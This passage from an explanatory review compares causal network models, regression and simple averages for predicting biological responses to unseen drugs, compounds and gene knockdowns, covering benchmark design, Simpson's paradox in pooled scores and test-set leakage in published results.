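To test wrong strengths, the researchers gave the causal model a strength of 1 instead of the correct 0.5 for each target of the ten two-target drugs. Its error on a random split tripled, even though every drug appeared in training. Regression's predictions did not change, because regression does not use B.

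The mistake did so much damage because it affected only some of the drugs. Data from the one-target drugs imply one size for the effects of X1, and data from the two-target drugs imply half that size, so no single network fits both. If the researchers had doubled the assumed strength of every drug, an unpenalised causal estimator would have halved T to compensate, and its predictions would have stayed the same.

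None of the three settings combines a missing drug with wrong targets, which is the most likely situation for a real new compound. Suppose the missing drug's listed target is X1 but it actually raises X2, so the outcome is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The causal model still predicts (1, 1.6, 1.2, 2.4, 0), and its squared errors add up to 8.56. Regression predicts no change, and its squared errors add up to 1. A causal model with a perfect network can therefore do much worse than predicting no effect if it starts from the wrong protein.

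In the simulation, the causal model leads on both test designs when the targets are correct, so the ranking does not reverse. For a reversal, the targets would have to be wrong enough that the causal model loses on the random split, but accurate enough that it still leads when a whole drug is left out.

### Results on the melanoma cells

For the random split, Long and colleagues trained on 62 conditions and tested on 27. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the roughly 300 predictions for each condition. For leave-one-drug-out, each test set contained every condition with the held-out drug, alone or in a pair. They ran the regression themselves, following the procedure in the CellBox developers' paper, and took CellBox's results from that paper.

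| Test | Linear regression | CellBox |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, correlation | 0.947 | 0.926 |
| Random split, mean absolute error | 0.093 | 0.105 |
| One drug left out, mean correlation | 0.784 | 0.780 |

Regression won on the random split. The regression has no term for interactions between drugs, so its high correlation suggests that the effect of two drugs together is close to the sum of their separate effects in these cells.

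That result matters for CellBox's intended use. Yuan, Shen and colleagues name the search for drug combinations as the model's main predictive application in their preprint, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Perturbation Biology*. If the candidates are untested pairs of drugs already in the screen, a random split is close to the right test, and the simpler model is the better choice.

Leaving out a drug removed regression's lead but did not put CellBox ahead. The change is in the direction theory predicts, but with only 12 drugs, a difference of 0.004 is too small to rank the two models.

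Long and colleagues set the missing drug's regression coefficients to zero and fitted the others as usual. They describe this as a crude benchmark, not a realistic assumption about the drug. They were surprised that the regression matched CellBox, because the test should favour a causal model.

### Why predicting no effect scores so well

Most of the test conditions include a second drug that is well represented in the regression's training data. The 89 conditions consist of all 66 pairs of the 12 drugs and 23 single-drug conditions, about two doses of each drug. Leaving out one drug therefore produces a test set of 11 pairs and usually two single-drug conditions. Over all 12 rounds, 132 of the 155 test cases (85 percent) pair the missing drug with one from the training data.

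For such a pair, regression predicts the effect of the familiar partner alone. It can estimate that effect from about 12 training conditions, made up of the partner's 10 pairs with other drugs and its single-drug conditions. It predicts no change in any response only in the remaining 15 percent of cases.

A simple calculation estimates the score a regression can get from the partner's effect alone. It assumes that the effects of two drugs add up, that all drugs have effects of similar size, and that the regression predicts each partner's effect exactly. If the effects of different drugs are unrelated, the correlation between the partner's effect and the combined effect is 1/√2, or 0.71. Including two single-drug conditions for which the regression predicts zero lowers the correlation to 0.68.

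Drugs in this screen often have similar effects. Korkut and colleagues found overlapping protein responses to drugs that target the same pathway. If the effects of two drugs have an average correlation of 0.3 across the responses, the expected score rises from 0.68 to 0.78, about what both models achieved. A model could therefore reach that score without any knowledge of the missing drug.

The simulation shows the same effect more clearly. Every simulated condition combines two drugs. When regression treated one of them as inactive, its mean absolute error tripled, but its correlation fell by only 0.13, to 0.845. For the melanoma cells, Long and colleagues report only correlations on the leave-one-drug-out test, so the models' errors could have differed in size without this showing in the results.

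CellBox tied even though it had information about the missing drug's targets as well as the same familiar partner drugs. The random split shows that a model with good estimates of both drugs can reach about 0.95, so there was room to improve on 0.78, but on average the target information did not raise CellBox's score above that.

The single-drug conditions would give a sharper test, because regression predicts zero for all 87 responses there, and any model that gets the direction and rough size of the main changes right will have a lower error. Another option is to subtract the partner drug's measured effect from each pair's response and score what remains.

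### Why known targets helped so little

Long suggests that the causal model did poorly because there were only 12 drugs for about 90 responses and because the list of direct effects was probably wrong in places. Both problems get worse when a whole drug is left out, since the network must be inferred from only 11 drugs and the prediction starts from the listed targets of a drug whose results were not in the training data.

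CellBox's developers have since given a similar view of how much data is needed. *Design of combination therapeutics from protein response to drugs*, their study of ovarian cancer cells, estimates that fitting such a model probably takes hundreds or thousands of targeted perturbations. The study had only seven and used a simpler analysis.

Steady-state data add to the difficulty because they show where each protein's level ends up but not which one changed first. In *Perturbation Biology* (2013), Molinelli, Korkut and colleagues built an earlier network model with nearly the same equation as CellBox and tested their fitting method on artificial data from a known network of 60 links. The method missed 17 links and inferred 37 that did not exist. Many of the false links joined proteins whose levels were strongly correlated for other reasons, such as a shared regulator. Molinelli and colleagues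 attribute these false links to the steady-state data. The method identified causes better when the simulated drugs had perturbed the proteins involved.

A causal model can also lose its advantage because of how it represents drug targets. Molinelli and colleagues gave each drug an "activity node", an unmeasured variable for the activity of the drug's target. The drug changes the node, and fitted links carry the change to the measured proteins. No links lead into the node, so if a drug never occurs in training, its node stays at zero in every training condition. The links out of it then have no influence on the fit, and the complexity penalty sets them to zero. Such a model predicts that an unseen drug does nothing, just as regression does.

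Korkut and colleagues also used activity nodes for the 12 melanoma drugs. Long and colleagues describe the drugs in CellBox as acting on measured proteins, which would avoid the problem. If CellBox's input files instead kept the activity nodes, CellBox should perform about as well as regression.

Long and colleagues think that causal models suit gene knockouts and knockdowns better than drugs, because drugs have more unintended targets. A later section describes tests on yeast knockouts that are relevant to this idea. Long and colleagues also expect larger screens with measurements at several time points to favour CellBox.

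### Earlier comparisons on the same cells

CellBox had looked much stronger when Yuan and colleagues (2021) introduced it as a way to build models that generalise beyond their training data. According to Long and colleagues, it beat three competitors on both the random split and leave-one-drug-out: the belief-propagation network model of Korkut and colleagues, a neural network, and a co-expression model, which relies on correlations between protein levels. Yuan and colleagues did not include linear regression in either test.

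CellBox therefore came first under both designs in 2021. When a simple regression model was added, CellBox fell to second place on the random split and to a tie on missing drugs, and the three models it had beaten also scored below regression. The held-out-drug test was not enough to establish that CellBox had learned to predict the effects of new drugs, because the 2021 comparison included no baseline for the score possible without that ability.

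The older network studies used a similar-sounding but easier test. Molinelli and colleagues treated SkMel-133 cells with eight drugs in 44 conditions: each drug alone at two doses, and all 28 pairs. They measured 16 protein levels and cell viability. In each of eight tests, they withheld the seven pairs that contained one drug but kept the results for that drug given by itself in the training set. They fitted 1,000 networks and kept the 100 with the lowest training error. The predictions had an overall correlation of 0.87 with the withheld results.

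This tests unseen combinations of familiar drugs. A regression can estimate the effect of the drug in question from its single-drug data and add the partner's effect, so the causal structure has no special advantage. The right baseline is the sum of the two separate effects, as it is for the gene pairs that Yu and colleagues studied.

Korkut and colleagues repeated the design with 12 drugs, withholding 11 pairs at a time and training on the other 78 conditions. To test whether existing knowledge about the network helps, they also extracted 154 known interactions from public databases. The fitting method favored models that included these interactions but could drop any that conflicted with the data.

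| Study and model | Data on the drug alone in training? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Molinelli and colleagues, all eight drugs | Yes | 0.87 |
| Korkut and colleagues, RAF inhibitor, no prior knowledge | Yes | 0.72 |
| Korkut and colleagues, RAF inhibitor, with prior knowledge | Yes | 0.84 |
| Korkut and colleagues, AKT inhibitor, no prior knowledge | Yes | 0.71 |
| Korkut and colleagues, AKT inhibitor, with prior knowledge | Yes | 0.81 |
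| Long and colleagues, CellBox, mean of 12 drugs | No | 0.780 |
| Long and colleagues, regression, mean of 12 drugs | No | 0.784 |

The table mixes different drugs and test conditions, so small differences mean little. Still, the networks without prior knowledge scored only 0.71 and 0.72 after training on the drug itself, while a regression that treated the drug as inactive averaged 0.784 on a harder test.

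Prior knowledge raised the correlation by 0.12 for the RAF inhibitor and 0.10 for the AKT inhibitor. The final average network kept 89 of the 154 known interactions. When the researchers replaced the known interactions with random ones, the method rejected significantly more of them, which suggests that the databases contained information relevant to these cells. Known interactions can partly make up for having few drugs in the data, because they constrain links that the model would otherwise have to infer from the data alone.

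It is not always clear which of these tests produced a published score. The code page for the Sander lab's *CellBox* lists leave-one-out options with and without single-drug conditions, as well as a "single to combo" task for predicting combinations from single drugs. Only removing a drug completely tests the ability that distinguishes a causal model from regression.

Laboratory follow-up provides some evidence that network models can predict interventions outside their training data. The model of Korkut and colleagues predicted that lowering the protein c-Myc while blocking BRAF or MEK would stop the resistant cells from growing. The researchers then tested JQ1, a drug that reduces c-Myc levels, and found that combining it with RAF or MEK inhibition stopped the cells' growth. Molinelli and colleagues also confirmed a prediction about inhibiting the protein PLK1. A regression on drug doses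 could not have proposed either target, because it cannot represent an action on a protein that its drugs do not cover. However, these are individual successes among the models' most promising candidates, and they do not provide an error rate for new drugs or a comparison with simpler ways of choosing targets.

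## What happens when models of cancer drug response must predict unseen drugs?

Current models of cancer drug response do no better on drugs absent from training than predicting each cell line's average response to other drugs. The evidence comes from public screens of hundreds of drugs and cell lines, so it is much broader than the comparison on 12 melanoma drugs. DrEval, the benchmark Bernett and colleagues published in May 2026, tests simple and complex models on random drug and cell line pairs, new cell lines, new tissues and new drugs.

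### How DrEval compares models

DrEval's main dataset is the CTRPv2 screen. The outcome is the natural logarithm of the IC50, the drug concentration that halves cell survival, so a low value means the cells are sensitive. Bernett and colleagues refitted all the dose-response curves with one program, fitting all repeats of each drug and cell line pair together. They discarded any IC50 more than a factor of ten outside the range of tested concentrations.

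The simplest predictors in DrEval are averages. Its standard machine-learning methods include penalised linear regression, random forests and neural networks. Most of these methods take a cell line's gene expression (how active each gene is) and a drug's fingerprint, a list of zeros and ones that marks which chemical fragments the molecule contains. Among the published models, SRMF uses matrix factorisation, SuperFELTR fits a separate model to each drug, and DIPK is a deep network that combines gene expression, gene interactions and an encoding of the drug's molecular structure.

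DrEval evaluates every model with ten-fold cross-validation. In each round, a grid search picks the settings with the lowest error on validation data. When the test drugs are new, the validation drugs are too, so DrEval avoids the excessive flexibility that comes from tuning on a random split. Simple and complex models get the same tuning. However, a grid search covers only a few of a deep network's possible settings, and Bernett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the deep models' scores.

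### Simpson's paradox

The mean baseline has an R² of 0.736 on random pairs, most of which comes from the drug averages. Cell-line averages alone give 0.060, and tissue averages alone give 0.025. A model can therefore score well by learning which drugs are potent, even if it cannot predict which cells are sensitive to a particular drug.

An invented example with three drugs makes the problem plain. Each entry is a measured log IC50, with a model's prediction in brackets.

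| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug P | 1 (3) | 2 (2) | 3 (1) |
| Drug Q | 6 (6) | 7 (5) | 5 (7) |
| Drug R | 11 (9) | 9 (11) | 10 (10) |

For every drug, the model ranks the three cell lines in reverse order. Anyone who used it to choose patients for drug P would treat those least likely to respond. Yet across all nine entries, the correlation between prediction and measurement is 0.88, and R² is 0.76, because the model predicts each drug's average potency correctly. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group.

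Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, writes the overall correlation as a weighted sum:

*r*(overall) ≈ *w*₁ × *r*(between drugs) + *w*₂ × *r*(within drugs)

The first correlation is between the predicted and actual drug averages. The second is between the predicted and actual values that remain after subtracting each drug's average. The weight *w*₁ is the product of the standard deviations of the actual and predicted drug averages, divided by the product of the two overall standard deviations. The weight *w*₂ is the same ratio for the remainders. In the example the weights are 0.94 and 0.06, so the overall correlation is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × (−1) = 0.88.

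In real screens, most of the variation in response also comes from differences between drugs. In GDSC2, another large public screen, Heo found that drug averages range from −5.2 to 10.3 on the log scale, while the standard deviation within a drug is about 1.5. In DrEval, DIPK's correlation on random pairs was 0.91 overall but 0.56 within drugs. It was 0.89 within cell lines, because drugs compared on the same line still differ in potency.

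Herbert, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Monotherapy cancer drug-blind response prediction is limited to intraclass generalization*, showed the same thing by shuffling the data. They first shuffled each drug's results among the cell lines, which destroys any link between a cell line's biology and its response but leaves the drug's average unchanged. Performance fell by only 10 to 15 percent. When they instead shuffled each cell line's results among the drugs, performance fell by 60 to 90 percent.

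### Scores with the averages removed

Bernett and colleagues therefore also report normalised scores. They subtract the mean baseline's prediction from both the measurement and the model's prediction, then calculate R² or correlation on what is left. In the three-drug example, the normalised correlation is −1 and the normalised R² is −3.

Subtracting the same number from the prediction and the measured response leaves the error unchanged, so if the baseline's errors average zero, normalised R² is the share of the baseline's squared error that the model removes. DIPK's correlation on random pairs is 0.91, and R² cannot exceed the square of the correlation, which is about 0.83. The baseline alone reaches an R² of 0.736, so DIPK removed at most about 35 percent of the baseline's squared error.

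The meaning of a normalised score changes with the test, because the baseline has no average for a drug or cell line missing from training.

| Test | Baseline prediction | What is left to predict, besides noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Drug and line averages combined | Interaction |
| New cell lines or tissues | Drug average | Line effect and interaction |
| New drugs | Line average | Drug effect and interaction |

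On new cell lines, the tuned random forest explained 19 percent of the remaining variance and DIPK explained 11 percent. No model did better than the random forest. Part of the unexplained variance is measurement noise, so even a perfect model would score below 100 percent.

The random forest's 19 percent may not come from predicting how particular drugs act on particular cells. On random pairs, adding cell-line averages to drug averages also removes 19 percent of the remaining variance. A model could therefore reach the same score on new lines by using gene expression to estimate how sensitive each line is to drugs in general.

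Predicting drug response in new tissues was harder than in new cell lines, although the ordinary scores barely fell because they still mostly reflected drug potency. The random forest's normalised correlation dropped from 0.43 on new cell lines to 0.29 on new tissues, and every model explained less than 8 percent of the remaining variance. Bernett and colleagues conclude that the models' success on new cell lines came partly from recognising the tissue.

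The models' ranking appears to depend on the test. DIPK did comparatively well on random pairs, though other models came close with far less training time. On new cell lines, DIPK fell clearly behind the random forest. This would be a full reversal only if DIPK had significantly beaten the random forest on random pairs.

Branson and colleagues provide a clearer case, also for new cell lines. They compared three published deep models with a neural network that received only identity labels for the drug and cell line. On random pairs, this network beat DeepTTA, the best of the three, with a mean squared error of 0.88 against 0.98. Labels carry no information about a new cell line, so the baseline for that test was each drug's average. DeepTTA did much better than this baseline, with an error of 1.57 against 2.19.

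The other two models, tCNNS and GraphDRP, both had errors of 2.41 on new lines, so they did worse than identity information alone on both tests. They described cell lines by their mutations and gene copy numbers, whereas DeepTTA used gene expression. Both did better than the drug averages once Branson and colleagues gave them gene expression too. Replacing chemical structure with a drug label made almost no difference here, changing DeepTTA's error from 1.57 to 1.575.

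### Results on new drugs

On new drugs, no model in DrEval significantly outperformed the cell-line averages, and R² was close to zero throughout. The comparison excluded SRMF and SuperFELTR because neither can make predictions for a drug that has no results in the training data.

Bernett and colleagues ranked the 11 remaining predictors by mean squared error in each of the ten folds. A Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ more than expected by chance, found no significant difference (p = 0.742), and none of the pairwise comparisons was significant. This p-value implies that the average ranks typically lay about 0.8 places from the middle rank of 6, compared with about one place if ranks were assigned at random.

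The near-zero R² means even the best model would be of little use for predicting the potency of a new compound. This is stronger evidence than the non-significant test on ten folds, which does not prove that the models are equally good.

The small number of drugs is a likely cause. Each round trains on about 490 drugs, and DIPK describes each one with 768 numbers. By the earlier least-squares calculation, that is far too few drugs, although regularisation reduces the number needed. Bernett and colleagues also blame the complex relation between a molecule's structure and its effects.

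The drug descriptors do seem to contain some information. When Bernett and colleagues gave each drug another drug's descriptors and retrained the models, performance fell most in the test on new drugs. That test may also have been too easy, since choosing test drugs at random can leave their close chemical relatives in the training data.

Scores on new drugs also vary widely with the choice of drugs. Branson and colleagues found that, in each of three divisions of the data, the deep models beat the cell-line averages on some measures, but not consistently. Herbert and colleagues kept the same 23 test drugs and trained 208 copies of one network, each on a different random half of the drugs in the screen. The correlation ranged from 0.169 to 0.517, so a gap of a few hundredths between two architectures on one split could easily reverse on another.

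### Simple predictors that score well

In *The specification game*, Codice, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) asked how high a predictor can score without learning what a test is supposed to measure. They used 172,114 IC50 values for 223 drugs and 948 cell lines from GDSC, the project behind GDSC2. They also built NxtDRP, an extended form of matrix factorisation that can use drug structure and data on the cells. They calculated each correlation over all test data, within each drug, and within each cell line.

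| Test and predictor | Overall | Within drugs | Within lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines: drug average | 0.85 | 0 | 0.88 |
| New lines: NxtDRP without cell data | 0.85 | 0 | 0.88 |
| New lines: NxtDRP with cell data | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| New drugs: line average | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0 |
| New drugs: NxtDRP without cell data | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

On new cell lines, a model with some ability to rank cells has an overall correlation of 0.87, barely above the 0.85 of a predictor with none. The within-drug correlation separates them clearly. On new drugs, however, predicting each line's average response gives a within-drug correlation of 0.50 without any information about the drug, because fragile cells tend to die under most treatments. Codice and colleagues therefore recommend within-drug scores for new cell lines and within-line scores for new drugs.

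By that standard, NxtDRP learned something about new drugs from their chemical structure, since its within-line correlation was 0.28 and the baseline's was 0. This is compatible with the near-zero R² in DrEval, because predictions can correlate with measured responses and still have errors as large as those from predicting an average.

An even simpler predictor did much better. Before screening a drug, researchers choose a range of concentrations, usually from what they already know about its potency. Codice and colleagues used the highest concentration in that range as the prediction for every cell line. On new drugs, this predictor's overall correlation was 0.61, higher than that of any model they tested. Adding the highest concentration to NxtDRP's inputs raised that model's overall correlation from 0.36 to 0.60.

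The tested range also affects the IC50. In GDSC, 62 percent of the IC50 values are above the highest concentration tested, so they are extrapolated from the fitted curve. The Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia, another public screen, reports the highest concentration tested when the IC50 would be above it, which is the case for 55 percent of its values. A predictor that always returns the highest concentration would therefore match the reported value exactly for more than half of that dataset.

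Codice and colleagues recommend predicting the area under the dose-response curve instead, which depends less on the chosen range. On this measure, average responses still vary more between drugs than between cell lines, so the choice of score still matters. DrEval's main results use IC50, and none of its baselines includes the highest concentration. A baseline that did might well beat all 11 predictors on new drugs, but it would not help with a compound so new that nobody could guess a suitable dose.

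### Do drug descriptors help to rank cells?

A doctor with a new drug may care less about its average potency than about which patients will respond. Heo studied this question with 233 drugs and 687 cell lines from GDSC2, and held whole drugs out of training. The main model was a ridge regression on gene expression and mutations, with or without a drug descriptor.

| Drug descriptor | Within-drug correlation on new drugs |
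|---|---|
| None | 0.645 |
| Chemical fingerprint | 0.646 |
| Known protein targets | 0.646 |
| Mechanism of action | 0.645 |
| Random numbers | 0.646 |

Heo also tried describing drugs by the measured changes in gene activity after treatment, which were available for 104 of the drugs. These measurements raised the within-drug correlation by 0.001 and lowered the overall correlation by 0.058. The mechanism label raised the overall correlation by 0.041 and left the within-drug correlation unchanged. Ranking these descriptors by overall correlation would therefore have ranked them by how well they predict potency.

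For ridge regression, however, the result follows almost directly from the form of the model, which adds a drug term to a cell-line term. The drug term is the same for every cell line, so it cannot change their ranking. A descriptor can affect the ranking only indirectly, by slightly changing the fitted coefficients of the cell features.

Heo's second model, a transformer network with 11.7 million parameters, is a fairer test because it can combine drug and cell information in more complex ways. Fingerprints raised its within-drug correlation by only 0.008, and neither targets nor gene-activity changes gave a significant improvement. Mechanism labels gave a small gain of borderline significance (p = 0.053) and did better than shuffled labels (p = 0.014). These results support Heo's conclusion that current descriptors add little, though there are few drugs for training a network of this size.

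Ranking cell lines by their average drug response also gives a correlation of 0.645, so the regression ranked cells no better than a list of which lines are generally sensitive to drugs. When the cell lines were new and had no such averages, the regression's within-drug correlation fell to 0.438. Ranking cells is therefore harder for new cell lines than for new drugs, even though potency is harder to predict for new drugs.

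Heo puts the practical ceiling at 0.754, the correlation between two versions of the screen for nine drugs tested in both. By that measure, 0.645 is 86 percent of what is achievable. This ceiling is probably too low, because both versions contain noise and a perfect model's predictions would not. If the versions are equally noisy, a perfect model would have a correlation of √0.754, or 0.87, with either one, and 0.645 is only 74 percent of that.

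### Training on drugs with the same mechanism

The mechanism of action was much more useful for choosing the training data. Heo held out one drug at a time and trained the ridge regression only on other drugs with the same mechanism.

| Mechanism | Drugs | Within-drug correlation, trained on all drugs | Trained on same mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR signalling | 7 | 0.425 | 0.799 |
| ERK MAPK signalling | 11 | 0.427 | 0.723 |
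| PI3K/MTOR signalling | 23 | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Receptor tyrosine kinases | 12 | 0.605 | 0.640 |
| Mitosis | 7 | 0.772 | 0.788 |
| Genome integrity | 13 | 0.742 | 0.730 |
| Apoptosis regulation | 13 | 0.524 | 0.515 |

The largest gains were for drugs that block one growth signal. Cells with a mutated EGFR gene, for example, are unusually sensitive to drugs that block the EGFR protein. A regression trained on all drugs has a single set of coefficients for the cell features, which mostly capture general fragility. Training only on EGFR drugs lets the coefficients capture what predicts response to those drugs. Drugs that damage DNA or stop cell division gained little or nothing, probably because general fragility already predicts their effects well. The EGFR gain also appeared in CTRPv2, where it was 0.371 for eight drugs.

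Heo also found an improvement when keeping all the drugs but giving those with the same mechanism 20 times the weight. The correlation rose to 0.655 for EGFR drugs and 0.673 for ERK MAPK drugs, and the average over all 233 drugs rose from 0.645 to 0.687. Herbert and colleagues trained networks on one mechanism at a time and found improvements for all five mechanisms they tried, with up to ten times less data.

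Heo concludes that the choice of training data limits these models more than the choice of descriptor does. The two are hard to separate for a linear model, because fitting a separate regression to each mechanism is equivalent to adding the product of the mechanism label and every cell feature as inputs. The label looked useless as a descriptor because the regression had no such products. The transformer could compute them itself and still gained far less, which is the better evidence for Heo's view.

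Both methods require knowing the new drug's mechanism and having already tested similar drugs. When the mechanism is unknown, a laboratory can test the new drug on some cell lines, find training drugs with similar results, and use those drugs' responses to predict how the remaining lines will respond. Heo found that 10 measurements barely helped and that 50 raised the within-drug correlation from 0.645 to 0.701. The method failed on PRISM, a screen of 1,079 mostly non-cancer drugs, because the training data contained no drugs that acted in similar ways. A drug with 50 measurements is no longer unseen, so this result is not directly comparable with the others.

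### Checkpoints chosen on the test data

Some published scores on new drugs are higher than these results would suggest because researchers used the test data to select the final model. A neural network trains in repeated passes over the data, called epochs, and researchers can save a copy of it, called a checkpoint, after each one. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score, instead of the best validation score, is a form of leakage.

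PASO, a deep model, has a published correlation of 0.745 on new drugs. Heo found that its public code calculated the correlation on the test drugs after each epoch and kept the checkpoint with the highest value. The code of two other well-known models, DeepCDR and DrugCell, followed the same pattern.

Heo then retrained PASO with a proper validation set, and the mean correlation over ten folds was about 0.51. Choosing checkpoints on the test data added 0.042, and reporting the best fold instead of the mean added another 0.20, bringing the result close to the published score. Most of PASO's inflation therefore came from the choice of fold. The large gap between the best fold and the mean is another sign that scores depend heavily on which drugs are in the test set.

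A difference of 0.042 is enough to change a ranking, and the bias affects some models more than others. Ridge regression has a single solution and no checkpoints to choose from, whereas a network trained for 200 epochs has 200 chances of a lucky test score. Comparing the two therefore favours the network even if both predict new drugs equally well. The within-drug correlation rose by only 0.004, because the chosen checkpoints were mainly those that happened to get the potency of the test drugs right.

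## What happens with unseen gene knockouts and compounds in gene-expression experiments?

Gene-expression experiments provide the clearest reversal in model rankings so far. A regression that uses chemical structure beats simple averages on a random split, but loses to them on compounds with unfamiliar structures. On unseen gene knockouts, simple averages have beaten much larger models in several benchmarks, although that result depends partly on the score. Each intervention has thousands of outcomes instead of one, so the choice of score can change the ranking even on the same test data.

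### How the experiments work

Active genes produce RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows how active that gene is. In a pooled knockout screen, biologists grow many cells together and use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter one or sometimes two genes in each cell. Perturb-seq combines this kind of screen with reading the RNA of each cell separately. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after the change. Instead, they average all the cells with the same altered gene and subtract the average of unaltered control cells. The difference is the response, a list with one number per gene.

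Most of the screens in the benchmarks below change a gene's activity rather than remove the gene. CRISPR interference lowers activity (a knockdown), and CRISPR activation raises it. The prediction task is the same as for knockouts.

Drug screens keep the compounds in separate wells. Sci-Plex 3, a screen of 188 compounds on three cancer cell lines, measures RNA in individual cells. DRUG-seq measures the combined RNA of each well.

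A pooled screen contains far more cells than interventions. One widely used dataset from K562, a leukaemia cell line, has 162,751 cells but 1,093 knockdowns. If researchers split the cells at random, the same knockdowns appear in both the training and test sets, and a lookup table built from the training cells predicts the test cells' response almost perfectly. A test on new knockdowns must put all cells with the same knockdown in the same set.

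### A reversal on new chemical scaffolds

The 2026 preprint *A leakage-aware benchmark for evaluating chemical and cellular generalization* compares averages with ridge regression on two drug datasets. OpenProblems has 553 measured responses and Sci-Plex 3 has 2,200. Each response is to one compound in one cell type or cell line.

The random split puts about a fifth of the responses in the test set. The scaffold split withholds about as many but keeps all compounds with the same scaffold on one side of the split. A scaffold is the core of rings and linkers in a molecule. Every test compound is therefore new, and so is its scaffold. A third, joint split tests new scaffolds in new cells. The researchers repeated the OpenProblems splits 100 times and the Sci-Plex 3 splits 30 times. Higher scores are better.

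| Dataset and predictor | Random | New scaffolds | New scaffolds and cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenProblems: overall mean | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.172 |
| OpenProblems: cell-context mean | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.172 |
| OpenProblems: drug mean | 0.287 | 0.234 | 0.172 |
| OpenProblems: ridge on fingerprint | 0.295 | 0.164 | 0.118 |
| OpenProblems: ridge on context and fingerprint | 0.362 | 0.234 | 0.118 |
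| Sci-Plex 3: overall mean | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Sci-Plex 3: cell-line mean | 0.232 | 0.230 | 0.076 |
| Sci-Plex 3: drug mean | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Sci-Plex 3: ridge on fingerprint | 0.243 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| Sci-Plex 3: ridge on line, dose and fingerprint | 0.292 | 0.189 | 0.060 |
| Sci-Plex 3: nonlinear model | 0.233 | 0.212 | 0.017 |

On OpenProblems, the ridge regression with both kinds of input scores higher than the cell-context mean on the random split (0.362 versus 0.303) but lower on new scaffolds (0.234 versus 0.307). The same happens on Sci-Plex 3, where the regression scores higher on the random split (0.292 versus 0.232) but lower on new scaffolds (0.189 versus 0.230). On new scaffolds, the scores varied by about 0.03 between repeats on OpenProblems and 0.02 on Sci-Plex 3, so the regression trails by about twice the usual variation on each dataset.

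The fingerprint seems to have served mainly to identify each compound. On the random split, ridge regression on the fingerprint alone scores almost the same as the drug mean, which only looks up past results. On new scaffolds, the drug mean falls back to the overall mean, which ignores the compound, and the fingerprint regression scores even lower (0.164 against 0.234 on OpenProblems). This fits the earlier calculation for a model with too many descriptors. The fingerprint in the preprint's nonlinear model has 1,024 entries, and a ridge regression on such a fingerprint has far more inputs than Sci-Plex 3 has compounds.

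The ranking of a second pair of models on Sci-Plex 3 also reverses between the two tests. The nonlinear model, which takes the expression of untreated cells as input along with the fingerprint, dose and cell line, scores lower than the full ridge regression on the random split (0.233 against 0.292) but higher on new scaffolds (0.212 against 0.189). It still doesn't outperform the cell-line mean by more than 0.001 on either test.

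In an artificial dataset, changing the split reversed which method had the lower error. Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, generated responses for 120 compounds directly from their fingerprints, with some noise. They then predicted each test compound's response by averaging the responses of the ten most similar training compounds. On a random split, this retrieval method had an error of 0.47, compared with 30.3 for predicting the mean response. When the test compounds had scaffolds absent from the training set, its error was 56.7, compared with 38.4 for the mean. Retrieval probably did so badly there because the ten nearest compounds often resemble one another, so their average is the response of a single, wrong chemical family.

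### Is it novelty or a smaller training set?

The scaffold reversal cannot be explained by a smaller training set, which can lower scores on a held-out test. The scaffold split leaves slightly more responses for training than the random split, averaging 445 versus 443 on OpenProblems and 1,773 versus 1,763 on Sci-Plex 3.

Unlike the other splits, the joint split makes much of the data unusable, because it withholds compounds and cells together. On OpenProblems, it leaves 334 responses for training and 27 for testing, and excludes 192. The researchers therefore drew random controls with the same numbers of training and test responses, so any remaining gap between the controls and the joint split cannot come from the number of responses.

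For the OpenProblems regression with both inputs, the gap was 0.218, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.208 to 0.228. Its joint score was 0.118, so the matched control must have scored about 0.336, slightly below the 0.362 on the full random split. The smaller training set therefore accounts for about a tenth of the total drop of 0.244. For the nonlinear model on Sci-Plex 3, the gap was 0.228, which implies a control score of about 0.245, no lower than its score on the full random split. The smaller training set therefore accounts for none of that model's drop.

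The controls match the number of responses but not the number of compounds. A random draw of 334 responses still includes most of the compounds in OpenProblems, while the joint split trains on only about four fifths of them. Part of the gap could therefore come from training on fewer compounds. A stricter control would remove some compounds from training entirely and test on those that remain.

The joint gap also combines the effects of new scaffolds and new cells. New scaffolds alone lower the OpenProblems regression's score by 0.128, about half of the total drop. Part of the rest is not specific to that model, because the score from predicting the overall mean also falls, from 0.234 to 0.172, when the cells are new.

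### Averages against large models on unseen knockdowns

Early tests of models for unseen knockdowns used weak baselines. GEARS, a neural network from 2023, predicts the effect of a new knockdown from genes with related functions. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared it with CPA, an existing neural network, a gene-network model, and a baseline that predicts no change. CPA cannot represent a gene that was never altered in its training data, and the no-change baseline is easy to beat because many knockdowns have similar effects.

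The later foundation models scGPT and scFoundation start with much more data. They first learn from the gene expression of millions of cells, without needing knockdown results, and researchers then fine-tune them on a particular screen. In *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025) used four datasets to compare both models with a baseline that predicts the average response to the training interventions. They also trained random forests on Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of gene functions. They scored predictions by the correlation across genes between the predicted and measured changes from control cells.

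| Dataset | Interventions | Training mean | scGPT | scFoundation | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson | 87 | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.739 |
| Norman | 284 | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.459 | 0.586 |
| Replogle K562 | 1,093 | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.269 | 0.480 |
| Replogle RPE1 | 1,544 | 0.628 | 0.596 | 0.471 | 0.648 |

The training mean beat both foundation models on every dataset, though it beat scGPT by only 0.003 on the Norman dataset, which includes pairs of activated genes. The random forest beat the mean on every dataset, so useful descriptors of unseen genes do exist, and a simple model can learn from them.

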